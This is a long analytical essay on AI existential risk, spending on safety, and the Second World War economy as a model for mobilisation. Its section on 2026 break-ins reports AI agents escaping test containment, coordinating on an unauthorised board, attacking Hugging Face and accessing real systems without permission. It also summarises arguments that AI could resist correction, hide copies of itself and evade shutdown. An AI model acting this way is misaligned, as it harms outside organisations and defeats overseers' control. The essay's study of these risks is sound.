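This is the opposite of Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28%. The main reason is that AI in their model makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives, while in Bostrom's it makes them live 35 times as long. His simplest model also values every extra year as much as the last. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is 42 years in expectation, so the model ranks it above 40 years for certain, though hardly anyone would choose it for themselves. Bostrom doesn't present a 97% risk as acceptable, and his later models allow for extra years gradually losing value.

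Those models also include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk, and a year of further work would lower it to 18%. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 0.8% of the world's population would die during that year. Someone alive today would have an 80% chance of surviving a launch now. With a year's wait, the chance of living through the year and then surviving the launch is 99.2% × 82%, or about 81%, so waiting is slightly better. If a second year of work would lower the risk by only another half a point, it would be better to launch after the first.

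Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very fast and pointless if it improves very slowly. He favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A discount rate of 3% generally lengthens the best delay, because it gives less weight to centuries of extra life.

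For simplicity, Bostrom gives everyone a constant yearly chance of dying before superintelligence arrives, which makes waiting look worse than it is. To leave people with 40 years on average, that chance must be 2.5%, about three times the share of the world's population that actually dies each year. In the example above, a 2.5% chance of dying each year would make waiting slightly worse than launching now. Many more of today's people would die during a delay of several decades, but fewer would die in the first few years than the model implies.

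In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people want more than long lives for themselves. They care about their descendants, and he doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. The point about consent is strong, since patients normally choose for themselves whether to have an operation, while here a few companies or governments would choose for everybody. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that he would not endorse the paper's narrow perspective all things considered, and says he offers it as one part of a more complicated view.

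Even within that perspective, the benefits of AI are an argument against delay, not against spending on safety. If a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, each percentage point of risk removed beforehand saves 35 times as many years as it would if they had only 40 left. Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions should therefore want to pay much more than Jones suggests for any research that makes AI safer without slowing it down. They would disagree with other supporters of AI safety mainly about moratoriums and long pauses, which cost little money but might lead to the deaths of people who are old or ill today.

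## Whether AI should come before other risks and causes

Someone who wants to reduce existential risk still has to choose which risk to work on. People who choose AI tend to give five reasons. They think AI is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe this century, that the catastrophe may come soon, and that the world spends very little on preventing it given the size of the danger. They also expect more work to reduce the risk. Finally, they think AI will raise or lower other risks, for instance by helping people design pathogens or vaccines.

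Timing is a reason to put AI first, separate from probability. Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI, spread evenly over a hundred years, is about 0.1% a year. If the same 10% fell within the next decade, it would be about 1% a year, and only people working now could reduce it. Much of the work on a danger expected in the 2080s can wait for people who will understand it better.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

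Donors often compare causes by three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort it gets already. In a version by Owen Cotton-Barratt, the three multiply to give the marginal value of a dollar:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

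Suppose AI has a 3% chance of killing all eight billion people this century, and pandemics are expected to kill 120 million. The expected death toll from AI is then 240 million. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 240 million | 120 million |
| Share of the risk removed by doubling one year's budget | 1% | 5% |
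| Present yearly budget | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Increase in the budget from an extra $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Lives saved by the extra $1 million | 4,800 | 300 |

In this comparison, pandemic work is five times as tractable, but $1 million spent on AI safety saves 16 times as many lives, mainly because AI safety's budget is 40 times smaller. The same $1 million spent on bednets would save 250 lives, at $4,000 per life.

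AI's lead over bednets is sensitive to the assumptions. If the AI budget grew to $5 billion, the extra $1 million would save 480 lives. If doubling the original budget removed only 0.05% of the risk, the extra $1 million would save 240, fewer than bednets would. Tractability is the factor with the least evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, did not explain what anyone should do about it. That is a fair objection to a case for spending money, though the danger could be real even if no remedy is known.

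### How likely an AI catastrophe is

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the survey that Jones cites, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question was limited to catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the answers depend partly on the wording. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world.

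The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 to test whether debate would bring people's forecasts closer together. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, and 80 specialists, many of whom study the risks being forecast. They made forecasts alone and then debated in teams over several months. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100.

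| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens cause extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 4% | 8% |

The debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups on AI, but both ranked it first among the causes of extinction. For disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first. So the claim that AI is the most likely cause of catastrophe is fairly robust for extinction, but much less so for someone who cares mainly about how many living people die.

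Replacing the 3% probability in the worked example with the superforecasters' 0.38% reduces the lives saved by $1 million of AI safety work from 4,800 to about 600. That is still twice the figure for pandemics, so the dispute over probability matters less here than the one over tractability.

The superforecasters' figure may also be low because they underestimated how fast AI would improve. On average, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But forecasters who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

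Several well-known researchers gave higher figures in 2026. On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models low but worries about systems that could improve themselves.

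Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview the same day, and said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk is as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. In October he gave 10% to 20% over the coming decades. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already complained that the number has no basis in science or research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of Hinton's interview with the Guardian, Hinton answered that he gives a number to convey that the danger is real, not to predict anything, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

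Huang is right that this is not a measurement, as Hinton admits. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates ranging from 99.99%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates describe different outcomes, and they are not independent, because the people who give them read each other's arguments. They do show that some of the people who know the technology best find the danger credible, which is enough to reject a probability of one in a million but not to decide between 1% and 10%.

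### What the 2026 break-ins show

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in what it believed was an isolated environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

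The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from other companies' test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' normal cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, and that mistakes in setting up the environments contributed. The British government's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

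These cases are relevant to a common argument about loss of control, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument is that people find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, and that some intermediate goals are useful whatever the system's final goal, such as gaining resources, staying switched on and keeping its goals unchanged. A system that pursued these could resist correction, and if it were also far more capable than people, it might succeed. Hinton is blunter in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), saying that even if nobody intends harm, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

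The Hugging Face attack is evidence for the first part of the argument. Agents with an ordinary assignment worked together to take harmful steps that nobody had asked for, and they got past a leading company's containment. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that such behaviour happened only in staged experiments.

The attack is much weaker evidence for the rest. A test of hacking ability encourages hacking, so it is a poor guide to how often agents would attack outsiders in normal use. According to METR, the agents wanted information about a test, which is very different from wanting power over people. The companies also stopped them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, said that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The break-ins happened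 months after the report came out, and they suggest that it may have underestimated how well AI systems can hide their actions and evade oversight. They don't show that any system could withstand a determined effort to remove it.

### War, pandemics and ordinary suffering

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published a comparison of hundreds of threats in October 2026. It put only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in its top category, threats that could cause human extinction by 2100. The AI entry also includes loss of control, despite its label. An accompanying editorial says the likelihood of both "remains low", according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

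Nuclear war has a history that AI lacks, with 22 accidents involving nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, by the commission's count. The commission also warns that famine after a nuclear war would reach countries far from the fighting. Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War*, an opinion article, argues that longtermists worry too much about AI and too little about war, and that war is both neglected and tractable. It points out that the world spends over $2 trillion a year preparing for war. Its claim that machines show no sign of becoming self-motivated is harder to defend after the events of July 2026. Its case for tractability is also weak, because nearly everyone has wanted peace for a long time without achieving it. But the article is right that war makes many other problems worse, including the risk from AI.

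AI also raises the risk of nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a launch, but that AI makes humans more likely to launch through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machine-led fighting. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) adds that AI could produce false alarms in early-warning systems and make a country doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, which would give it a reason to fire early. Current Affairs warns that if the United States and China divide the world into rival AI blocs, a small incident might draw in everyone's allies, as in the First World War. Working to keep those two countries at peace therefore also reduces AI risk.

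Engineered pandemics are similarly hard to assign to one risk. Swoboda and colleagues describe an AI system for finding medicines that researchers easily repurposed to produce thousands of potential chemical weapons. If AI helps someone make a pathogen, we could count the deaths under AI or under biology. Counting them under AI moves AI up the ranking, but the best protection may still be better ventilation, vaccines and checks on DNA orders.

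The commission's second category contains 15 threats that are much more familiar. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100* lists climate change, air pollution, childhood malnutrition, smoking and the collapse of health aid among them. The commission measures each threat by the years of healthy life at stake between 2025 and 2100, which is the difference between a plausible best scenario and a plausible worst one. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, every threat in this category exceeds one billion years. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* notes that education and inequality rank surprisingly high beside pandemics and conflict.

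A rough calculation puts extinction on the same scale. Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left have 320 billion years of life remaining, so a 0.3% chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about one billion years. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI would only just put it in the commission's second category, while the specialists' 3% implies an expected loss of nearly ten billion years. For someone who counts only living people, AI is therefore one large problem among many if the superforecasters are right, and probably one of the largest if the specialists are. Even if the specialists are right, the next dollar might do more good against smoking or malnutrition, which have well-tested remedies.

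### The distraction objection and two others

Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object that talk of extinction draws attention from the harm AI already does through misinformation, invasion of privacy and biased decisions. In the version of the objection that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from the popular press, critics argue that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they call for self-regulation, turns discussion to future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

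Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of this. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased data, for example, may do nothing about loss of control.

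One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so they are not neutral. Their evidence can't show how much attention present harms would have received otherwise. But their argument about public debate is the stronger one, because one worry can easily draw attention to another.

A government that moved 5% of GDP into AI safety would have to take workers and money from other areas, including some from work on fraud, discrimination or disease. The objection that AI risk distracts from other problems is therefore strong against a mobilisation, though it is weak against a sentence about extinction signed by scientists.

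Another popular argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, we needn't spend much on studying superintelligence, since we have good reasons to deal with those failings anyway. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the badly configured test environments were an ordinary human mistake, but seeing why that mistake is dangerous takes some knowledge of what AI agents might try.

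Others say that humanity will have plenty of chances to stop dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for power and chips until the whole economy ran without humans. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn off the computers.

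Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could hack its way to resources, hide copies of itself and prepare for an attempt to shut it down. This answer relies heavily on how superintelligence is defined, and being cleverer may not be enough to run a chip factory. They are more convincing about the difficulty of stopping anyone from building one. People would have to recognise the dangerous system in advance, and rivals would have to agree not to build it. No leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023. The Hugging Face case supports both sides. OpenAI did contain its agents, but by its own account it did not find until 20 July that they were probably behind an attack that had ended a week earlier.

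### Why catastrophes cannot be ranked one at a time

All these comparisons assume that we can assess each danger separately and then rank them. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can give the wrong answer. Even if preventing each of several catastrophes would be worth its cost on its own, it may be a mistake to prevent them all.

In their model, a catastrophe permanently destroys part of everyone's consumption. Suppose there are two, and that h in the Ramsey rule is 2. People would give up 20% of their consumption forever to remove catastrophe A, which would cost 10%. They would give up 15% to remove B, which would cost 14%. Both projects pass a cost-benefit test. To compare combinations, we score each one as follows:

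1. The benefit of removing a catastrophe is w/(1 − w), where w is the share people would give up to remove it. That makes 0.25 for A and about 0.18 for B.
2. Add the benefits of the catastrophes removed to 1.
3. Multiply by the share of consumption left after paying for each.

| Catastrophes removed | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.25 × 0.90 = 1.13 |
| B only | 1.18 × 0.86 = 1.01 |
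| A and B | 1.43 × 0.90 × 0.86 = 1.10 |

The best choice is to remove A and live with B. As long as both threats remain, B might strike after A has already impoverished society, when further losses hurt most. Removing A rules this out, so people would then give up only about 12% to remove B, which is less than removing it would cost.

With extinction, though, removing one risk can increase the gain from removing another. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone this century and an engineered pathogen has an independent 10% chance. Humanity then has a 72% chance of surviving both (80% × 90%). Removing the pathogen risk raises this to 80%, a gain of eight percentage points. If the AI risk is already gone, removing the pathogen risk raises the chance of survival from 90% to 100%, a gain of ten points. Thorstad's correction for other risks uses the same reasoning.

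It is hard to say in general whether success with AI would make other work more or less valuable. A well-aligned system that could stop pandemics would make today's pandemic research less important, while one that merely did no harm would make it more important. Either way, although "AI first" is useful advice for a donor with $1,000, it is a poor plan for a government with $1 trillion, which needs to choose a combination of projects.

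### From extinction to concentration of power

Longtermists themselves have begun to disagree about which danger from AI comes first. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift in attention from machines that kill everyone to small groups of people who use AI to gain extreme power. She gives three changes in the world that might justify it:

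- Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago. Language models learn human concepts from human writing and can often work out what a vague request means, so wholly alien goals seem less likely. More people also work on the problem, which may lower the value of adding another.
- AI is improving steadily and fairly fast. That gives ambitious people time to see that controlling superintelligence would be useful, but may not give governments time to prevent it.
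- The American federal government seems unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than she would have expected.

In a reply, MacAskill argues that most AI takeovers would not end the human species. Supporting all of present civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a few AI systems that cared slightly about keeping some people alive would need very little to do it. He thinks humanity would have over a 50% chance, and perhaps an 80% chance, of surviving past 2100 after losing power to AI. At 80%, a 10% chance of an AI takeover implies only a 2% chance of extinction. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, finds the arguments that humanity would probably die out quite compelling. MacAskill's argument seems weakest for the takeover itself, when the systems might kill people because they were in the way, however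 few resources it would take to keep them alive afterwards.

MacAskill also argues that work against AI-enabled concentration of power is more neglected than AI safety, which he estimates gets ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality. In a survey he ran at a summit in February, participants ranked concentration of power first among nine causes, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warns that they may not be typical.

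Hutchinson is not sure how far to follow the trend. She still suspects that most effects other than extinction fade over time. She also suspects that the shift has social causes, since concentrated power is easier to discuss with people who find extinction far-fetched, and political division in America makes democracy feel urgent. Ben Millwood, a commenter, answers her doubt about lasting effects by noting that if settling space is what ends the time of perils, it might preserve our institutions and ideas as well as our species.

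People outside longtermism have a similar worry for different reasons. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming and says the danger is the "technofascists" who control the software. She and MacAskill disagree about almost all of the forecast, but both have reason to care who controls AI.

Many measures help with both dangers. Hutchinson mentions a pause in AI development and protection for whistleblowers. Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. A government that took over the leading AI companies might be able to enforce stricter safety rules, but it would also hold the kind of power that many longtermists have come to fear.

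## What a wartime economy is

Most comparisons between existential risk and war refer to the United States between 1940 and 1945, when the federal government spent more than a third of what the country produced on fighting. It got these resources partly by taxing, borrowing and buying, as governments do in peacetime, and partly by command. Officials decided which factories could have steel, stopped car production and set the price of tea.

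### How much of the economy moved, and how fast

The finance writer Ben Hunt, in an essay reposted on reallyducksoup, says the war's share of American output peaked at 37% in 1943. The official figures in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* are nearly the same.

| Year to June | Defence spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $1.7 billion | 1.7% |
| 1941 | $6.4 billion | 5.6% |
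| 1942 | $25.7 billion | 17.8% |
| 1943 | $66.7 billion | 37.0% |
| 1944 | $79.1 billion | 37.8% |
| 1945 | $83.0 billion | 37.5% |
| 1947 | $12.8 billion | 5.5% |

Hunt is right about 1943, although the peak came in 1944. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* excludes what the army and navy would have cost anyway, and puts the cost of the war alone at 35.8% of GDP in 1945. Purchases by all levels of government, including spending on schools and roads, rose from 15% of GDP in 1940 to 48% in 1943, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025).

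Most of the change took about two years. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2025) calculates that barely 5% of the period's defence spending came before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The US armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to over 12 million in 1945.

The economy also grew. The official percentages imply a GDP of about $98 billion in 1940 and $209 billion in 1944, of which everything except defence made up about $96 billion and $130 billion. Official consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the non-defence economy stayed roughly the same size in real terms. On these figures, the war mainly used extra output, and took much less from what civilians already had than defence's 37% share of GDP suggests.

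At the peak, Britain and the Soviet Union each spent more than half of their national income on the war. Britain conscripted unmarried women for war work, and the Soviet government, which already planned its economy, moved over 1,500 factories east to keep them from the German army. The United States had a much larger economy, and its factories were not being bombed. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) reports that the United States at its peak made considerably more munitions than Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union combined.

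### Paying for it

The government extended the income tax from about four million people to over forty million, and from 1943 employers deducted it from wages. It also taxed excess profits heavily. These taxes covered less than half of federal spending. In the year to June 1943, the government spent $79 billion and its gross debt rose by $63 billion, from 55% to 79% of GDP, according to the official table *Federal Government—Outlays and Debt*.

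Households lent part of the money by buying war bonds, which also left them with less to spend on scarce goods. Banks lent much of the rest. Borrowing on this scale would normally push up interest rates, but the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to buy government debt at prices that kept the rate at 0.375% on three-month loans and about 2.5% on long-term bonds. It created new money to do so.

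Cheap borrowing made other controls necessary. People had more money but few extra goods to buy, so prices would have risen quickly without controls. Once the government fixed prices, customers wanted more meat and petrol than the shops had, so it had to ration both.

### Who got the steel

At first the government tried to allocate materials by giving each contract a priority rating, from A-1 down. Manufacturers had to complete the higher-rated work first. But an official who gave a contract a low rating might be blamed if it was late, so nearly everything became A-1, and contractors passed the same rating on to their suppliers. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added still higher ratings, a process people called "priorities inflation".

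A steel mill can use a ranking to decide which order to fill first, but the government can't use it to work out how many tanks and ships it can order. The War Production Board, which President Franklin Roosevelt set up in January 1942, inherited this problem. Its economists, including Simon Kuznets, warned that the military was asking for more than the country could make.

The Board's eventual answer was the Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced ranks with quantities for steel, copper and aluminium. It worked as follows:

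1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy or the Office of Civilian Supply, told the Board how much of each metal it needed.
2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor received a number that served as a ration ticket. Contractors passed these numbers to their suppliers along with their orders, until they reached a mill.
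5. The mill filled the order and reported its shipments to the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the Board expected mills to produce about 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.9 million, possibly to keep the mills under pressure.

Many historians have credited the Plan with the success of the whole mobilisation, because munitions output rose by almost 80% between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the monthly figures don't fit this account. The Plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when munitions production had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Production of most kinds of munitions had started to grow faster in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor. By the time the Plan was working, metals were no longer very scarce, and agencies didn't pass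 on all of their allotments.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the early delays may simply have been the time it takes to build factories and weapons, and they compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush of 1849. They argue convincingly that the Plan can't have caused the boom, which came before it. But their evidence doesn't show that the economy could have done without command altogether, because the government was the one enormous customer and had also conscripted millions of men and closed down competing industries.

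### Cars, prices and workers

Civilian car production stopped in February 1942. Restrictions on refrigerators and washing machines began the same month, according to Albion Alumni's account of war production. A ban on car production saves metal and leaves a car company with idle assembly lines and a strong reason to bid for military work.

Price controls also covered minor goods. On 10 February 1942 the official bulletin *Victory* (1942) announced new or tighter price ceilings on tea, cocoa, wool, used barrels, old rags and the cloth for insect screens, as well as on iron and steel. Households received ration books, and to buy sugar, meat or shoes they needed coupons as well as money. Coupons mattered because, under a price ceiling alone, scarce goods go to whoever gets to the shop first.

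The government had less control over civilian workers than over materials. It limited wages, drafted soldiers and exempted many workers with essential skills from the draft, but Congress never gave it a general power to assign civilians to jobs. Most people who moved to shipyards and aircraft plants did so because jobs were available there and paid well.

### Taking the risk away from companies

A company that built a tank factory in 1941 risked having no customers a year later. The government reduced this risk in two ways. Many of its contracts were "cost-plus", meaning that it paid whatever the work cost plus a fee, so the company was unlikely to lose money. It also paid for factories itself and let private firms run them. Field estimates that by 1944, government-owned plant had added about 50% to the privately owned capital in manufacturing.

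In *Wartime Socialization of Investment* (2004), the economist Robert Higgs reports that net private investment from 1942 to 1945 was minus $6.2 billion, which means that private owners as a whole did not replace all the capital that wore out. Net government investment over the same period was $99.4 billion. Higgs argues that most of what the government built had little or no value except for winning the war.

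Cost-plus contracts got factories started quickly, but they gave companies little reason to save labour or materials. That trade-off is reasonable when a month's delay would do more harm than the waste. Such contracts also need a buyer who can tell whether the product works, because a supplier whose costs are covered can keep producing something useless.

### Research under contract

Winning the war also required things that nobody yet knew how to make. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, oversaw much of this work. Committees of civilian scientists asked the armed forces what they needed, proposed ideas of their own, and looked for the university or company best able to do each job. The Office, which ran few laboratories itself, then signed a contract that covered the costs, including overheads, and let the researchers stay at their own institutions.

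The Office of Scientific Research and Development spent roughly half a billion dollars on more than 2,000 contracts, about a quarter of one per cent of a single year's US output. It funded radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the effort to mass-produce penicillin. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that the Office started dozens of programmes, including research on atomic fission, before the army took over work on the bomb. People who want to copy the wartime model often mention only the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

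Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, use data on all the inventions the Office funded and find that its spending helped to create clusters of technology companies across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs until at least the 1970s. They also find that it permanently moved American invention towards the fields it had supported. This doesn't quite show that the country invented more in total, because some of the scientists involved would have done good work in other fields.

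Gross and Sampat think several features of the Office are still useful in a crisis, but they warn against generalising too far from the war. One difference is that the military was waiting to use what the Office developed. The navy could put a new, working radar set on ships and soon learn whether it found submarines.

### Whether it made the country richer

Many economists have treated World War II as proof that massive public spending can end a depression, because unemployment almost disappeared and measured output soared. Higgs disputes this in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), arguing that the usual statistics mean little in a command economy. When the government drafts millions of men, unemployment falls whether or not anyone is better off. A bomber adds to GDP at the price the government paid for it, although households cannot consume it. Official price indexes also miss the decline in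 quality and the time people spent looking for goods.

This also weakens the estimate that civilian output held steady, which depends on those price indexes. But Higgs's point is about living standards. He doesn't deny that the United States produced an extraordinary quantity of weapons, which was its goal.

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), Field finds that the war did not teach manufacturers to produce more efficiently. Total factor productivity in manufacturing (output per unit of labour and capital combined) fell by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, after rising by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. Companies had to switch suddenly to unfamiliar products, shortages interrupted production, and managers hoarded materials. Much of what workers learned applied only to goods that the country stopped making in 1945.

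The best evidence against Field's argument is that nearly every weapon got cheaper to make as factories gained practice. Field replies that the B-24 and the later B-29, both heavy bombers, each got cheaper over time, but a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24 on average. Whether bomber factories became more productive depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s, and there was no market to test that. He therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, when factories were making civilian goods.

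In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, the economic historian Hugh Rockoff says Field's book argues this case persuasively, but the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical. If Field is right, a mobilisation costs more than its budget, because changing products rapidly makes all manufacturing less efficient. Field's account is compatible with Gross and Sampat's because they describe different things. Knowledge of electronics was useful after the war, even though practice at making B-24s was of little use.

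### What the conversion relied on

About one American worker in seven was unemployed in 1940 on the official count, so a lot of the early expansion didn't take workers from other jobs. But the recovery had started well before the war. *How WWII Reduced US Productivity* (Conversable Economist, 2023) notes that manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941. Field describes 1942 as the year in which surplus turned into shortage, and by then the government had to take resources from other uses. An economy that starts near full employment would face shortages almost at once.

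**Known products.** Car companies already made trucks, and the army could buy them straight from civilian assembly lines. Tanks and aircraft were harder, but engineers had working designs and knew roughly which machines and materials they needed. Even so, Kuznets estimated that war industries in early 1943 were only about 75% as efficient as comparable industries had been in 1939.

The American war economy had a goal that people could count. In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft that year. Officials could see each month how many had arrived, and generals could tell them which ones were good. The count was a crude measure of military strength, but factory managers could use it to decide what to do next.

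More money might still have produced something without these conditions, as the research contracts show. But research was a tiny part of the spending. Nearly all of the 37% went on pay, supplies and weapons that somebody already knew how to produce.

### Crash programmes

A crash programme is a single urgent, well-funded project that leaves most of the economy unchanged. The table compares the war with three examples: the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon programme, and Operation Warp Speed, which paid for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Costs are in the dollars of the time, and the figures for the three programmes are approximate.

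| | Total cost | Share of US GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | $296 billion | 35.8% |
| Manhattan Project | $2 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $25 billion | 0.4% |
| Operation Warp Speed | $18 billion | under 0.1% |

At its largest, the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, roughly one for every hundred in the armed forces. It relied on wartime powers, and its managers could claim the highest priority rating for materials. This worked because the project was small. One programme can get its materials first without much effect on the others, but when thousands of contracts have the top rating, somebody has to decide how much each of them gets. For the same reason, a government could make a crash programme on AI safety its first priority without creating anything close to a wartime economy.

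Hunt puts American output at $30 trillion in 2025, which gives an idea of what various shares would mean now.

| Share of output | Amount per year | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $300 billion | Over twice the peak share of Apollo or the Manhattan Project |
| 5% | $1.5 trillion | More than national defence, which took 3.7% in 2024 |
| 40% | $12 trillion | Slightly more than the peak share of the Second World War |

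Shulman and Thornley's programme against global catastrophes would take about 0.14% of GDP, a smaller share than Apollo took. Jones's simplest calculation gives 5% a year, over ten times Apollo's share, but neither level of spending would need rationing. The United States spent 10% of its GDP on defence in 1957 without limiting how many cars people could buy. It paid with taxes and left most prices to the market.

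In a wartime economy, the government directs production as well as spending heavily. Governments resort to such command when they want a very large share of output quickly and would drive up prices by trying to outbid everyone else. A sudden demand for 5% of output might cause the same problem on a smaller scale if it were all concentrated on one scarce input, such as advanced chips or the few people with the right training.

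### Three uses of the comparison in debates about AI

Some people cite the Second World War to argue for far more spending on AI safety, although people disagree about how much the money would improve safety. They usually want a large share of money, talent and computing power to go to research, so the Office of Scientific Research and Development is a closer precedent for their proposals than the tank factories.

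Others use the term to describe the construction of data centres. Hunt calculates that companies plan to spend $4 trillion to $5 trillion on AI in the United States over four years, about as much as the Second World War cost after adjusting for inflation. Because the economy is bigger now, this comes to a little under 4% of GDP a year, about an eighth of the share that defence took from mid-1941 to mid-1945, which averaged over 32%. Hunt puts the spending at "only" about 15% of GDP, but that figure compares four years of spending with one year of output.

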